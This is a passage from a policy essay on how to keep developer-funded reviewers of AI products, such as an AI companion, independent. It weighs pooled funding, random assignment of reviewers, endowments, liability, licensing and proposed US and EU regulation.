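| The developer controls the payments. | The money could come from a pool or an endowment. |
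| The reviewer wants more work from the developer. | A reviewer could serve once and then be ineligible for several years. |
| The reviewer expects a harsh report to cost it that work. | The law could make an indulgent report cost more. |
| People who expect to lose money bend their judgement, even if they mean to be honest. | Some don't: two of the three commercial boards turned away the fake study's paying sponsor. |
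| So a developer-funded reviewer can't be independent. | This follows only if every earlier step holds. |

The fifth step is plausible as a tendency, but it doesn't hold in every case. The Oversight Board's criticism of Meta is another counterexample. Still, people who rely on a review can't count on having found an exception, so it makes sense to change the arrangements in the first four steps.

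Pooling fees, as in the fund described in Tech Policy Press, doesn't settle who chooses the reviewer. If each company could still choose its own, reviewers would still compete to please companies. Having a third party assign reviewers fixes this, but the third party must then be independent too. A random draw might assign a cybersecurity specialist to review the AI companion, so the third party could draw from a short list of people with the right skills.

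The best evidence for combining these measures comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly placed some plants under a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants also cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much each contributed. Judging an AI companion is also less exact than measuring emissions, so rechecking would be harder.

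A large enough fixed endowment gives reviewers more security than a yearly fee. If the companion's permanent panel costs $125,000 a year and its fund earns 4% after inflation, the fund would need about $3.1 million to pay the reviewers indefinitely. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a small developer probably couldn't. Fixed terms would limit the risk that reviewers with this security become lazy or out of date.

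Legal duties work differently, by making leniency risky. Suppose a review firm charges $50,000 per review and expects six more contracts from a developer if it stays on good terms, so a harsh report would cost it $300,000 in fees. If being caught in a whitewash would cost the firm $2 million, that threat outweighs the lost fees only if the chance of being caught is above 15%. The main US federal office for research protection inspected fewer than 1% of the boards it oversees each year. A duty enforced that rarely wouldn't change the firm's calculation much.

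AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes relying on liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a model's risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to be accurate. This is a good approach for harms that lead to successful lawsuits. It is weaker for the AI companion, because a teenager who slowly stops seeing friends may never have a claim against anyone, and an insurer has no financial reason to consider harm it won't have to pay for.

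Developer funding therefore makes independence harder, but not impossible. The most dangerous arrangement, which is also the easiest to set up, is one in which the developer chooses the reviewer and decides on the next contract after reading the report, and nobody checks the work.

### What the law could add

AI companies have started to ask for outside constraints. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories. It would also let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that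 the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

Such a law would prevent a developer from dismissing the evaluators after a bad report, which no contract can do. Much would depend on who could serve as an evaluator. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which a voice companion would be very unlikely to do.

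The criticism about licences is fair, because without them anyone could open an evaluation firm that promised fast approval. But a licence is useful only if somebody checks the applicant, and a weak one may be worse than none if it makes a bad reviewer look official. The GAO's investigators registered their fake board with the federal health department (HHS) through an online form, and the department gave it a number and listed it in a public directory. The investigators could then advertise the board as "HHS approved".

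Licensed reviewers may also compete for customers. The AI Frontiers article describes proposals in which the state sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to certify developers. The Dispatch discusses a California bill, SB 813, that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an organisation licensed by the state's attorney general. Developers who can choose among these organisations can pick the most lenient one, much as a sponsor can shop for a review board. The state would need to assign organisations to developers, or compare the organisations' results often enough to notice if one approved everything.

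There is some agreement on what the rules should cover. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four open letters on AI from 2026 and found that all four treated independent oversight as essential and three called for shared standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also called for codifying and enforcing the conditions for credible evaluation. But the letters had few signatories in common and different priorities, so their agreement on the word "independent" may break down when a law is drafted.

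According to The Next Web in August 2026, the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't protect a private panel from dismissal, though, and the Commission can't hold an ethics review of every companion app.

Reviewers in public bodies may be protected from a company's chief executive but still face pressure from a president. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5, its most capable public model, days after launch. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that the government cited national security, while Anthropic said that rival models could do the same things and that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. Outsiders had no way to judge whether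 the government was right. Leicht warns that executive intervention is volatile because political opponents may reverse it and security agencies may move decisions far from democratic control.

The United States might instead create a regulator like FINRA, the body that supervises American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that the industry and the administration could soon agree on this model. FINRA collects fees from the firms it regulates, but they can't legally do business with the public without joining. A firm that dislikes a ruling therefore finds it much harder to leave, although the industry could still try to influence who runs the regulator.

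Any public body would also need people who understand the models. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. It supports a bill to create a market for independent verification, so that more of this expertise could develop elsewhere. Until that happens, officials will have to hire from the developers, borrow their staff or trust their test results.

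Some useful laws would need much less technical knowledge. An official doesn't have to understand how a voice model works to find out whether a developer dismissed a reviewer after a critical report, withheld a promised document or punished an engineer for answering questions. In the AI companion case, a law against these actions would protect the panel without requiring the government to decide whether lonely people should have such a companion.
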